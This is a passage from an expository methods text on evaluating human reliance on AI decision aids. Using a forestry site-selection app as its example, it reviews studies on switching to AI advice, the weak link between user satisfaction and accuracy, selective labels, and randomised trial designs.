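Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate people's willingness to switch from their ability to tell good advice from bad. They measure that ability with:

d′ = z(share of good advice adopted) − z(share of bad advice adopted)

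Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that people adopt good and bad advice equally often. The pooled shares above give a d′ of about 0.4. Group A would score 0.5 and Group B would score −0.8. Group B's score is negative because it adopts bad advice more often than good.

### What do the mistakes cost?

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two problems. People may switch too often or too rarely overall, or they may switch about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Counting right and wrong responses also treats all errors alike. If 60 percent of saplings would survive at the original site, moving to a site where 59 percent would survive counts as the same error as moving to bare rock.

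Their solution is to compare people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who makes perfect use of the available information. They define reliance itself as the switch fraction, since reliance has no meaning when the person and the AI choose the same thing. They then compare four results, which in the example are numbers of good sites:

- The baseline is the better of always keeping one's own choice (60) and always following the tool (70), so it is 70.
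- The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve. If the information is good enough to identify the better site every time, this is 90.
- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve by switching exactly as often as the real officers. All 26 switches would go from poor sites to good ones, giving 86.
- The actual result is 70 for Group A and 58 for Group B.

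The gap between 90 and 86 is the reliance loss, which comes from switching the wrong number of times. The gap between 86 and the actual result is the discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases. The discrimination loss is 16 sites for Group A and 28 for Group B. To compare studies on one scale, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 20 here. The reliance loss becomes 0.2 for both groups, and the discrimination loss becomes 0.8 for Group A and 1.4 for Group B.

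This can help a forest department decide what to fix. Persuading officers to move more often would recover at most four sites, while helping them recognise bad recommendations could recover four to seven times as many. The baseline also shows that Group A, although it improved, did no better than the tool would have done alone.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did over-rely on it, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

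The benchmark is the weak point because it may be too high. If officers could not tell from the screen or the ground which site was better, even an ideal decision-maker would fall short of 90, and some of the discrimination loss would be unavoidable. All measures of appropriate reliance also require researchers to know which choice was better. For trees, finding out can take years, so a study that ends with the planting season can report agreement and switching but not appropriate reliance. Researchers could measure appropriate reliance sooner by using prepared cases based on old plantings with known results.

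### Switching to random advice

People sometimes follow advice even when it is random. Salim, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking*, asked eight drug shop dispensers in Tanzania to diagnose ten written cases each, choosing from four conditions. The software then picked a different answer at random and presented it as an AI's, without giving reasons. The dispensers could keep their first answer, adopt the AI's or choose something else.

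The dispensers adopted the AI's answer in 20 of the 80 cases and changed to another answer in five. One dispenser never adopted it, while another did so in seven cases out of ten. Afterwards, they rated the AI 4.5 out of 5 for reliability and 4.75 for helpfulness, although it had been right in only 22 cases and their own first answers had been right in 25.

If 25 percent of forest officers changed their site after seeing a poor ePSA rating, that would be evidence that the ratings influenced them, but not that the ratings were sound. Advice without any real expertise behind it could produce the same switch fraction.

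The experiment made switching more likely in some ways. After each case, the interviewer revealed a supposedly correct answer that was meant to support the AI. The dispensers' own first answers were little better than guesses, so they had good reason to doubt themselves. Forest guards who know their land may be harder to persuade. The rate is also imprecise, since without the dispenser who switched seven times it would have been 13 out of 70, or 19 percent.

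A few of the 20 switches to the AI's answer may have been second thoughts that the AI didn't cause. Five other answers changed to one of the two conditions that neither the dispenser nor the AI had picked, an average of 2.5 per condition. If second thoughts were equally likely to lead to the AI's answer, they would explain two or three of the switches.

### Other reasons for moving or staying

Practitioners change their choice of site more often in the field than in a laboratory, because there is more time for circumstances to change. A landslide may block the road to a site, or villagers may want the land for grazing. Researchers can estimate how often this happens from a control group of officers who record a first choice and report their final site weeks later without seeing any ratings. If 20 of 100 officers with the app change sites and 12 of 100 without it do, the app accounts for about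 eight of the 20 changes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 18 percentage points, so those eight could also be due to chance.

Being watched also affects how often people switch. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 online freelancers to categorise blurred pictures with help from an AI that was right 85 percent of the time. All of them knew that a human resources specialist would assess them for better-paid work and had been told to judge only their likely accuracy on the same task. The specialist would also see how often a randomly chosen two-thirds of the freelancers had changed an answer to match the AI.

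| Results for 449 workers | Switching private | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switches as a share of all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches as a share of disagreements | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers whose switching was visible rejected more advice, much of it good, but did not give better first answers or become more selective about when to switch. Almog found that they feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. The fear was reasonable, because when some of the workers later rated each other's records, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer.

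Higher forestry officers can see what guards send through ePSA, which could affect whether guards follow its advice. A guard who wants to look experienced might resist the advice, while one whose superior had promoted the app might follow it against their own judgment. A study that tells the department when guards switch sites could therefore change the behaviour it measures.

Sometimes the person using the app does not make the decision. If a divisional officer sees a poor rating and orders a guard to change sites, the app has affected the choice, but the change does not show whether the guard trusts the app. If the officer gave the order for another reason, the app may have had no effect, even if the guard opened it that morning. Orders can also prevent changes. Rana and Varshney note that senior officials impose planting programmes across the whole state without first assessing the sites.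 The app could include a question about who chose the final site and why, though guards may be reluctant to blame a superior in writing.

Finally, practitioners may not carry out a change they planned. Suppose 26 of the 50 officers whose first choice differs from the recommendation select the recommended site in the app. Six of them then find they cannot get saplings there before the rains end, so they plant at their original site. The switch fraction is 52 percent when measured by selections in the app but 40 percent when measured by where officers plant.

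### Checking where the trees went

Researchers can verify a site change in four main ways, each of which covers a different part of the story.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's own report | Why the site changed and who decided | Officers forget, want to please, or misjudge what they would have done |
| App log | When somebody saw the rating, and the choices entered before and after | A choice on the screen may not lead to planting |
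| Location trace | Whether the phone went to the new site | An officer may visit without planting, or leave the phone behind |
| Site visit | Whether new saplings are in the ground, and where | Visitors cannot see where the officer first meant to plant |

A convincing study needs both a log with a time-stamped first choice, which is the best evidence of the original plan, and a site visit, which is the best evidence of what finally happened. Clicks alone, such as those on ePSA or on the overdose-risk map in PROVIDENT, a trial in Rhode Island, are much weaker evidence because people can look at a place on a map without going there.

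The coordinates and photographs that guards send through ePSA already supply some of the necessary evidence. The photographs can show the view to the north, south, east and west, so an inspector could compare them with the hillside. Phone coordinates should usually place a planting in the right 265-metre cell, except near a cell boundary or where steep valley walls block the signal.

Measured areas are less reliable. A guard at Shalogani complained that the app's GPS measurements made sloping plots look smaller than they were. A flat map has this effect because sloping ground has more surface than its outline on the map, about 22 percent more at 35 degrees. Inspectors should therefore compare the positions of the old and new boundaries, not just the number of hectares.

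Researchers also need a rule for what counts as a different site. The divisional forest officer at Kunihar started with 8 hectares and ended up using 5 of them, which is a smaller planting but hardly a new location. One possible rule is that a site has changed if less than half of the planted area lies within the original boundary. They should set the rule before the season starts, so that they cannot choose the one that gives the most changes.

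Inspectors can visit a random sample of the reported changes instead of every site. If they visit 30 and confirm 24, the Wilson interval for the share of reported changes that are genuine is about 63 to 90 percent. They should also check some sites where nobody reported a change, because an officer may move without updating the app.

### When staying put is useful

If an officer's first choice is the best one, a good tool should recommend the same site. In the example of 100 officers, the tool confirms the choices of 40 who picked good sites. This might let them skip a second survey or order saplings earlier. Researchers can estimate the trips and hours saved by comparing these officers with a control group.

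Asking people whether they saved time is less reliable. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start were more likely to feel that it had sped them up than those who had to give their own answers first. Their median time per X-ray was shorter, at 139 seconds compared with 152, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Greater confidence is not necessarily a benefit either. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites research in which people became more confident in their decisions after receiving advice, whether or not they took it. In the example, the tool's recommendations also match the poor sites that ten officers have chosen, which could make those officers less likely to reconsider.

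The best response to a poor rating may be to keep the site and change the method. Rana and Varshney argue that in many unsuitable places, helping the forest to regenerate naturally can work better than planting. A count of site changes would not include an officer's decision to do this, even if ePSA's rating had prompted it.

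## Do people who rate a tool highly decide better with it?

To find out whether officers choose better sites, researchers must either test them on prepared cases with known answers or wait years for trees to grow. A ten-minute questionnaire could replace these studies if high ratings went together with good decisions.

People who rate a tool highly might decide better with it than people who don't, but ratings can still fail to identify the best tool. In an invented example, guards try two suitability maps. With either map, the guards who rate it highly choose the better site slightly more often than those who don't. The colourful map has an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, and the plain one 3.8. But guards choose the better site 60 percent of the time with the colourful map and 70 percent with the plain one. A department that went by the ratings would buy the worse map, so it needs experiments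 that compare tools as well as correlations between users' ratings and their decisions.

### Judging the fat on a plate

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to judge from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI, which was right 75 percent of the time, explained its answers either by showing four photographs of similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

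In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would answer. Predicting the AI's answer is a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the decision the tool is meant to support. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
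|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% with similar plates, 41% with ingredients | 63% with similar plates, 48% with ingredients |

People preferred a different explanation when they had a real decision to make, so the proxy task did not predict which one they would like. Nor did it reveal the difference in how well people caught the AI's mistakes. The people making real decisions preferred the explanation that left them more likely to accept a mistake.

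Buçinca and colleagues also watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, make the real decision while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations. If so, thinking aloud in a usability test can change the preferences the test is meant to measure.

The paper concludes that ratings did not predict performance, but its results are mixed. When the AI was right, people did slightly better with ingredient lists than with similar plates (81 percent, compared with 78). Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, overall accuracy works out at about 73 percent with ingredient lists and 74 percent with similar plates. The ingredient lists, which were more popular, were therefore worse for catching errors but hardly worse overall. In another comparison,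 higher ratings went with higher accuracy. People who saw explanations found the AI more helpful than those who saw only recommendations (3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.26), and they were also more accurate (74 percent, compared with 68).

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Later work on other kinds of software includes clearer exceptions. In *Impact of Usability Mechanisms* (2024), a family of experiments on interface features, adding a "Preferences" feature more than doubled task completion, raised satisfaction by about 70 percent and cut the time taken by about 17 percent. It makes sense that ratings improve when software no longer stops users from finishing a task, because users notice that kind of problem more easily than they notice bad advice.

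### How closely do satisfaction, speed and accuracy go together?

HCI researchers argued about whether users' ratings match their performance long before they tested AI explanations. *Measuring usability* (Nielsen and Levy, 1994) compared users' preferences with their performance in 57 published studies. In about three-quarters of them, users preferred the design with which they performed best. However, Frøkjær and colleagues (2000) had 87 people solve 20 information-retrieval tasks about programming, and found almost no correlation between how quickly people worked and how good their solutions were.

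Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, obtained the raw data of 73 studies and calculated the correlations themselves. "Accuracy" in this table covers error rates, task completion and the quality of the result:

| Measures compared | Number of studies | Average correlation (95% confidence interval) | Studies with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
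| Accuracy and speed | 54 | 0.247 ± 0.059 | 87% |
| Speed and satisfaction | 45 | 0.196 ± 0.064 | 81% |
| Accuracy and satisfaction | 39 | 0.164 ± 0.062 | 86% |

A correlation of 0.164 is weak. Of two randomly chosen users, the more satisfied is also the more accurate only about 55 percent of the time.

The last column helps to explain why Nielsen and Levy's result looks so much better. The papers they used rarely gave enough statistical detail to calculate correlations, so they recorded only whether preference and performance favoured the same design, and a tiny advantage counted as much as a huge one. If Hornbæk and Law had recorded only the direction, they could have reported that accuracy and satisfaction went together in 86 percent of studies. Nielsen and Levy also compared averages for each design, which removes much of the variation between users that weakens a correlation.

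The results are therefore compatible. The design that people prefer is usually somewhat better, but a person's satisfaction only weakly predicts their accuracy. In the studies where Hornbæk and Law could make a direct comparison, error rates were about 13 percent with preferred designs and 18 percent with the others.

The timing of ratings also matters. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) replied to Hornbæk and Law with data from 90 usability tests, mostly from industry. Correlations between measures ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 when people rated each task separately, and were weaker when they rated the whole test at the end. A guard's rating of ePSA's advice on one hillside may therefore be more informative than a general opinion at the end of the season. However, the guard would have to rate that advice without knowing whether the saplings will live, while people in a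 usability test can often tell whether they have completed the task.

A few of Hornbæk and Law's studies asked people how well they had done. In six studies, people's assessments of their own accuracy correlated with their measured accuracy at 0.22 on average. In five studies, their impressions of speed correlated with the time they took at 0.30 on average. Hornbæk and Law call these correlations negligible, but both are larger than the correlation between accuracy and satisfaction. With so few studies, Hornbæk and Law could not rule out a true correlation of zero.

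### Programmers who felt faster

Researchers can also ask people how much time a tool saved them and compare the answers with a record of their hours. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

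Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. But tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. A task that took 119 minutes with AI would typically have taken about 100 minutes without it. If AI had saved 20 percent, as the programmers believed, the same task would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

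The programmers also reported the measured times, recording how long they had worked on each task. They judged the tasks reasonably well, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times they later reported. But they misjudged how long the same work would have taken the other way, which nobody observes because people do each task only once. A forest department would probably learn more by asking guards how many hours they spent on each site survey than by asking how much time ePSA had saved.

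Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the slowdown to other programmers or to later AI. Their participants knew the code extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Only 44 percent had used the main AI tool before, although the slowdown was similar for those who had and those who hadn't.

From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a second experiment with newer AI, 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. The 10 programmers who had also taken part in the first study took 18 percent less time with AI (95 percent confidence interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new ones took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks the true savings were larger, because many people who expected a lot from AI refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR's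 *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that more recent models speed up programmers materially.

Programmers liked the tools in both periods, so their approval could not have shown when the tools began to save time.

Saving time is also different from doing more valuable work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked in three differently worded questions how much AI increased the value of their work, they gave median estimates between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for extra tasks that are now quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. A guard might similarly use an app to produce a well-presented report that nobody needs.

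Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who were more likely to know about the earlier experiment, gave lower estimates than any other group.

### Better than working alone, but worse than the AI

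People who rate an AI tool usually compare it with working unaided, and they rarely know how well the tool would do without them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, made both comparisons, using 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. The losses were mainly in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created content showed gains.

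The nutrition experiment fits this pattern. People without AI were right 46 percent of the time, while those given AI recommendations and explanations were right 74 percent of the time. The second group had good reason to call the AI helpful, but they could have scored 75 percent by copying all of its answers.

Newer evidence supports this. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled in 2026, switching to the AI's answer gave people a net gain of four or five correct answers per 100 cases. Always following the AI would have gained them about eight.

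A forest department may still have good reason to leave the decision to its guards. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A guard who can see rocks that a satellite can't may well decide better than the AI. As AI improves, however, people will probably add accuracy to fewer decisions.

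In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), more than 400 crowd workers played a game in which they drilled for imaginary oil by clicking on squares of a map. Most of them had a tool that suggested where to drill. People working alone had median scores of 80, 66 and 61 points per click on the easy, medium and hard maps, higher than the 69, 65 and 60 that the most accurate version of the tool scored by itself. People using that version scored 88, 71 and 62.

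The players' behaviour was a better guide to the tool's quality than their opinions were. They drilled fairly close to the squares suggested by the more accurate versions, but with the least accurate version they soon drilled about as far from the suggested square as they would have by clicking at random. However, the median scores on a questionnaire about the tool's acceptability differed by less than 5 points out of 40 across the three versions. Many players had ignored the worst version and still gave it a moderate rating. High scores were significantly more common for the better versions, so the ratings did contain some information about quality.

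### Fewer needless treatments, more missed ones

Even measured accuracy can mislead if researchers report only the average. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a common safety feature, in which an AI withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and asks the user to decide. They gave 259 US clinicians nine written cases each, based on real patients who were struggling to breathe. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and each needed its own treatment.

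The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that were probably wrong. These are the results for the conditions that the AI usually got wrong:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
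| Treated when there was no need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when there was a need | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad predictions seems to have worked fairly well by the measure in the first row, where the drop from 62 to 55 percent was not statistically significant. Needless treatment also returned almost to its original level. But clinicians missed 42 of every 100 treatments that patients needed, a statistically significant increase from the 31 they missed when working without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a missed treatment may do more harm to these patients than an unnecessary one.

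When the AI did not mention a condition, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not. Or the conditions the AI did mention may have come to mind more easily. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

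The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the change. The researchers also identified the wrong predictions by checking the patients' true diagnoses, which a tool in real use could not do.

A planting app could produce a similar shift if it left uncertain cells blank. Guards might avoid those cells, so fewer saplings would be planted on rock but more good hillsides would stay bare. Researchers should count the two errors separately and ask the department how serious each one is.

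### Why people misjudge their own results

People may mistake saved effort for saved time or better work. One programmer in METR's first study said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69 percent of the participants kept using the main tool after the study ended. Becker and colleagues suggest that some may have been trading speed for ease, although others noticed no difference in effort. Less effort is a real benefit, so someone could honestly rate a tool highly even if it made their work slower.

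Late feedback makes such mistakes harder to correct. In the oil game, players saw the result of each click immediately and had 75 chances to learn whether the suggestions were good. Solans and colleagues point out that professionals rarely get such quick feedback. A forest officer who leaves after three or four years may never see how a planting turned out. Even one who stays sees only the chosen site and has to guess how the saplings would have done elsewhere.

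Explanations can also increase people's trust in a tool without improving its advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they truthfully revealed the bias. They suspect that people in their own study found the ingredient lists tiring to check and accepted the AI's answer instead, perhaps assuming that something so demanding must be competent. Adding a fluent paragraph about soil and slope to the same prediction could probably raise the ratings of a chatbot such as WhereToPlant. Researchers could test this by showing the paragraph to only half of the guards and including some sites where the prediction is known to be wrong.

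### What ratings are good for

Accurate advice doesn't help if people stop looking at it, and their opinions of a tool can give some warning that they will. In METR's second experiment, some people liked AI enough to give up paid work rather than go without it. Strong dislike could just as easily make guards abandon an app. The evidence that milder opinions predict use is weaker, since Turner and colleagues' review found that usefulness ratings predicted actual use less well than people's stated intentions did.

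Comments can also reveal defects that an accuracy score would miss, such as ePSA's crashes and the wrong roles on CAIA's relationship map. Users can see these defects, but they are much less able to judge whether an unfamiliar hillside would have suited trees better.

Some effects exist only in the user's experience, so researchers have to ask about them. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld predictions than when they had no AI. A tool that made every decision slightly more tiring could wear people out over a year, even if their accuracy held up during a 20-minute study.

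Surveys are also cheap and quick, and METR recommends them despite its doubts about the answers. It advises researchers to define carefully what they want people to estimate, and to prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people who do the work. Range officers who go back to look at the trees from many plantings might judge the ePSA app better than a guard who has used it once.

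Low ratings are often easier to act on than high ones. If most guards say an app is slow and confusing, the department has something to fix, whether or not the scores are right. But if most call it excellent, the department still needs to test whether it helps them choose better sites.

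## When does a changed decision mean a better outcome?

Suppose a forest guard gives up a planned site, plants where ePSA shows a higher rating, and an inspector confirms that the saplings are in the ground. To conclude that the app led to a better outcome, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The app caused the move.
2. The new site was better for trees than the abandoned one.
3. The crew planted the new site and looked after it properly.
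4. The move did not cause losses elsewhere that cancel out the gain.

Testing the first premise requires a control group, because officers also change their decisions for other reasons. The second premise is especially doubtful for ePSA. Rana and Varshney acknowledge that they had little data on the quality of its predictions and relied on staff feedback to confirm that quality. They also warn that chir pine stunted by poor local conditions can look in satellite images like thinly wooded land with room for more trees.

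Even if saplings survive well at highly rated sites, they may add little forest. Only 14 of the sites for the 2020 monsoon had a high rating, and on average about 94 percent of their area was already open or moderately dense forest, so young trees might have come up there without planting. Researchers should compare a planted site with similar land that nobody planted, as well as with the site the officer gave up.

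The third premise can fail because ePSA's recommendations don't cover which species to plant or how many trees, so a crew could plant the wrong species on a good hillside. New plantations also need years of protection. According to Dialogue Earth's *Tree planting pushes out pastoralists in the Himalayas*, the forest department fences them off for five to 15 years, and some herders have deliberately grazed their animals on the seedlings in protest.

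### How much difference can a few moves make?

A tool's average benefit is the share of decisions it changes multiplied by the average gain from those changes. Suppose 20 percent of officers switch planting sites because of the app, and their plantings succeed 60 percent of the time instead of 50. (Success could mean that at least half of the saplings are alive after five years.) The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points. If everyone else's plantings succeed 50 percent of the time, the overall success rate rises from 50 to 52 percent.

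An experiment with 80 percent power to detect this difference needs:

plantings per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The two groups together would need about 19,600 plantings, which would take nearly 13 seasons at the 2020 rate of 1,546 sites. If only 5 percent of officers changed their decisions, the average benefit would be half a percentage point, and each group would need about 157,000 plantings.

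These figures are correct only if the plantings are independent. Plantings in the same valley share a drought and often an officer, so a real trial would need more of them. Counting surviving saplings, instead of classing each planting as a success or failure, would reduce the number needed. If average survival rises by the same 2 points and the standard deviation across plantings is 30 points, each group needs only about 3,500 plantings.

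Researchers cannot limit the study to sites where officers moved, even though detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent there would take only about 385 plantings per group. They would need a comparison group of officers without the app who would have moved with it, and they cannot tell which officers those are.

Officers who had the app but kept their original sites are a poor comparison group for those who moved, since the app encourages people to leave their worst sites. Suppose the movers' original sites would have succeeded 40 percent of the time, their new sites succeed 50 percent of the time, and the other officers' sites succeed 60 percent of the time. The movers do 10 points worse than the officers who stayed, even though moving raised their success rate by 10 points. The comparison could also overstate the benefit of moving if careful officers are both more willing to move and better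 at keeping saplings alive.

In a randomised experiment, researchers can estimate the gain per move by dividing the overall benefit by the share of officers who moved because of the app. Here the estimate is 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points. The division also multiplies the margin of error by five, so ±3 points on the overall benefit becomes ±15 points on the gain per move.

A better way is to identify comparable cases before anyone sees the advice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that a tool can record what it would have recommended to the control group without showing it to them. If every officer also enters a first choice, researchers can limit the analysis in both groups to cases where the app and the officer disagree. Suppose they disagree in half of the cases, and 40 percent of those officers switch when they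 see the advice. That is still 20 percent of officers overall, but the benefit among the cases analyzed is 4 points instead of 2. Each group then needs results from only about 2,450 plantings.

### The hillside nobody planted

Even careful follow-up at the new site does not show researchers how trees would have grown on the abandoned one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, which arises when people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. In the paper's example, a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether that person would fail to return.

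*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when an AI system would have refused a loan that a loan officer approved, but there was no repayment record when the system would have approved a loan that the officer refused. Similarly, old planting records can show whether a tool is right to reject sites that officers planted, but not whether it is right to recommend sites they passed over, which is a serious gap for a tool meant to find better sites.

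Having outcomes only for the places people chose to plant affects both training and testing. In an invented example, 100 hillsides look identical in satellite images, but half have a spring that keeps saplings alive in dry months. Guards plant only the 50 with a spring, and 70 percent of the saplings survive. A model trained on those records predicts 70 percent survival for all 100 hillsides. It appears accurate when researchers test it on planted hillsides left out of the training data. But if only 30 percent of saplings can survive without a spring, survival will fall far below the prediction when the department plants the other 50.

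*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to selected patients, so a study limited to those patients can misjudge how well another test works.

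One common correction gives extra weight to rare choices. If guards planted only five of 100 steep, rocky sites, each of the five would count 20 times. But the correction fails if they planted none, because there are no planted sites to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such gaps are common, because people consistently reject cases that seem clearly unsuitable to them.

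Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed another method, contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being stricter than others. Suppose one officer plants 90 of 100 proposed sites, and a stricter colleague plants 80 of another 100. Researchers take the first officer's 90 sites and drop the 10 that the tool rates lowest. They know what happened at the remaining 80, so they can compare the failures there with those at the stricter officer's 80. If 20 of the tool's sites failed and 24 of the stricter officer's did, the tool was better at choosing which sites to drop.

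The comparison is fair only if both officers had similar land to choose from. Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, but a forest officer's post determines which hillsides they cover. Contraction also cannot test recommendations to plant where even the more lenient officer would not plant.

A forestry crew can plant a small test plot on both the abandoned site and the new one, whereas a judge cannot both release and detain the same person. About 385 pairs of plots would usually be enough to detect a rise in success from 50 to 60 percent, provided the crew looked after both plots in each pair equally well. This would test the second premise directly, but it would not show how often the app makes officers change sites.

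### Randomising the advice

Researchers can randomise who sees the advice even when nobody can try both options. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes such an experiment in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment came with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the number was even. The judge still made every decision, so nobody had to follow an untested algorithm.

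A simple comparison of the two groups shows whether the advice reduced new crimes, but not whether it improved the judge's decisions. New crimes might fall because the judge demanded bail from more people, including many who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

Imai and colleagues therefore grouped arrested people by how they would behave under each decision. Some would commit a crime whatever the judge decided, some would do so only if released without cash bail, and some would not commit one either way. Good advice should make the judge stricter with people whose crimes bail would prevent and more lenient with those who pose no risk.

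Nobody can observe a person's type, so the researchers had to estimate the effects from recorded characteristics. This method works if the records contain everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. The judge also read a police affidavit and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family, so the researchers checked how much their results would change if that assumption were wrong.

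In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid this assumption. In an invented example, forestry officers decide whether to plant each of 2,000 proposed sites, and a random half of the sites come with ratings.

| | Without ratings | With ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and failed | 300 | 220 |
| Planted and succeeded | 500 | 480 |
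| Left unplanted | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The ratings prevent 80 failed plantings, but they may also lead officers to pass over good sites. Nobody can count those sites directly because no trees were planted there. But because the researchers assigned the ratings at random, the groups with and without ratings should contain about the same number of sites where trees would succeed. If officers with ratings plant 20 fewer of these good sites, they must leave 20 more of them bare. The ratings would then prevent four failed plantings for each additional good site left bare, so they are worth having unless leaving a good site bare is more than four times as bad as a failed planting.

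The method assumes that advice affects the outcome only through the decision. In the bail trial, this meant assuming that arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen a score. In forestry, a guard who sees a poor rating might plant the site anyway but take less care over it. The rating would then reduce tree survival without changing the decision.

A department might also want to know how the ratings would perform if officers had no say. Ben-Michael and colleagues can give only a range for this, because there are no results for sites where the tool would recommend planting but officers would not plant. If these make up 10 percent of all sites and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a formula in D'Amour's commentary gives a range 20 percentage points wide for the difference in mistakes when data from only one group are used. Combining the two groups can narrow the range. *Triage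 Score* (2026) produces a single estimate by again assuming that the recorded information covers everything relevant. That assumption would be hard to defend here, because guards may know things about their land that the records leave out.

Sometimes the decision has little effect on the outcome. The bail trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), estimated that bail would deter only about 5 percent of arrested people from misconduct. If so, even perfect advice about bail could have prevented very little misconduct.

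### When people get used to the tool

People may respond differently to a tool's advice after they have used it for a while. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this. They distinguish four effects, which are easiest to see with invented numbers:

- The ratings raise planting success by 4 points the first time officers use them (the immediate effect).
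- Officers gradually stop checking the ground for themselves, which costs 3 points (the habituation effect).
- The overall benefit for experienced users is therefore 4 − 3 = 1 point (the global effect).
- If the app then goes offline, these officers do 2 points worse than colleagues who never had it (the skilling effect).

A one-week trial would detect only the 4 points. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving the tool to some people throughout, withholding it from others throughout, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. This design needs more people because each comparison uses only some of the participants.

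A cheaper design would show each officer the ratings for a random subset of sites. But it has the same weakness as a within-subject experiment, because officers carry over what they learn from the ratings to the sites where the ratings are hidden.

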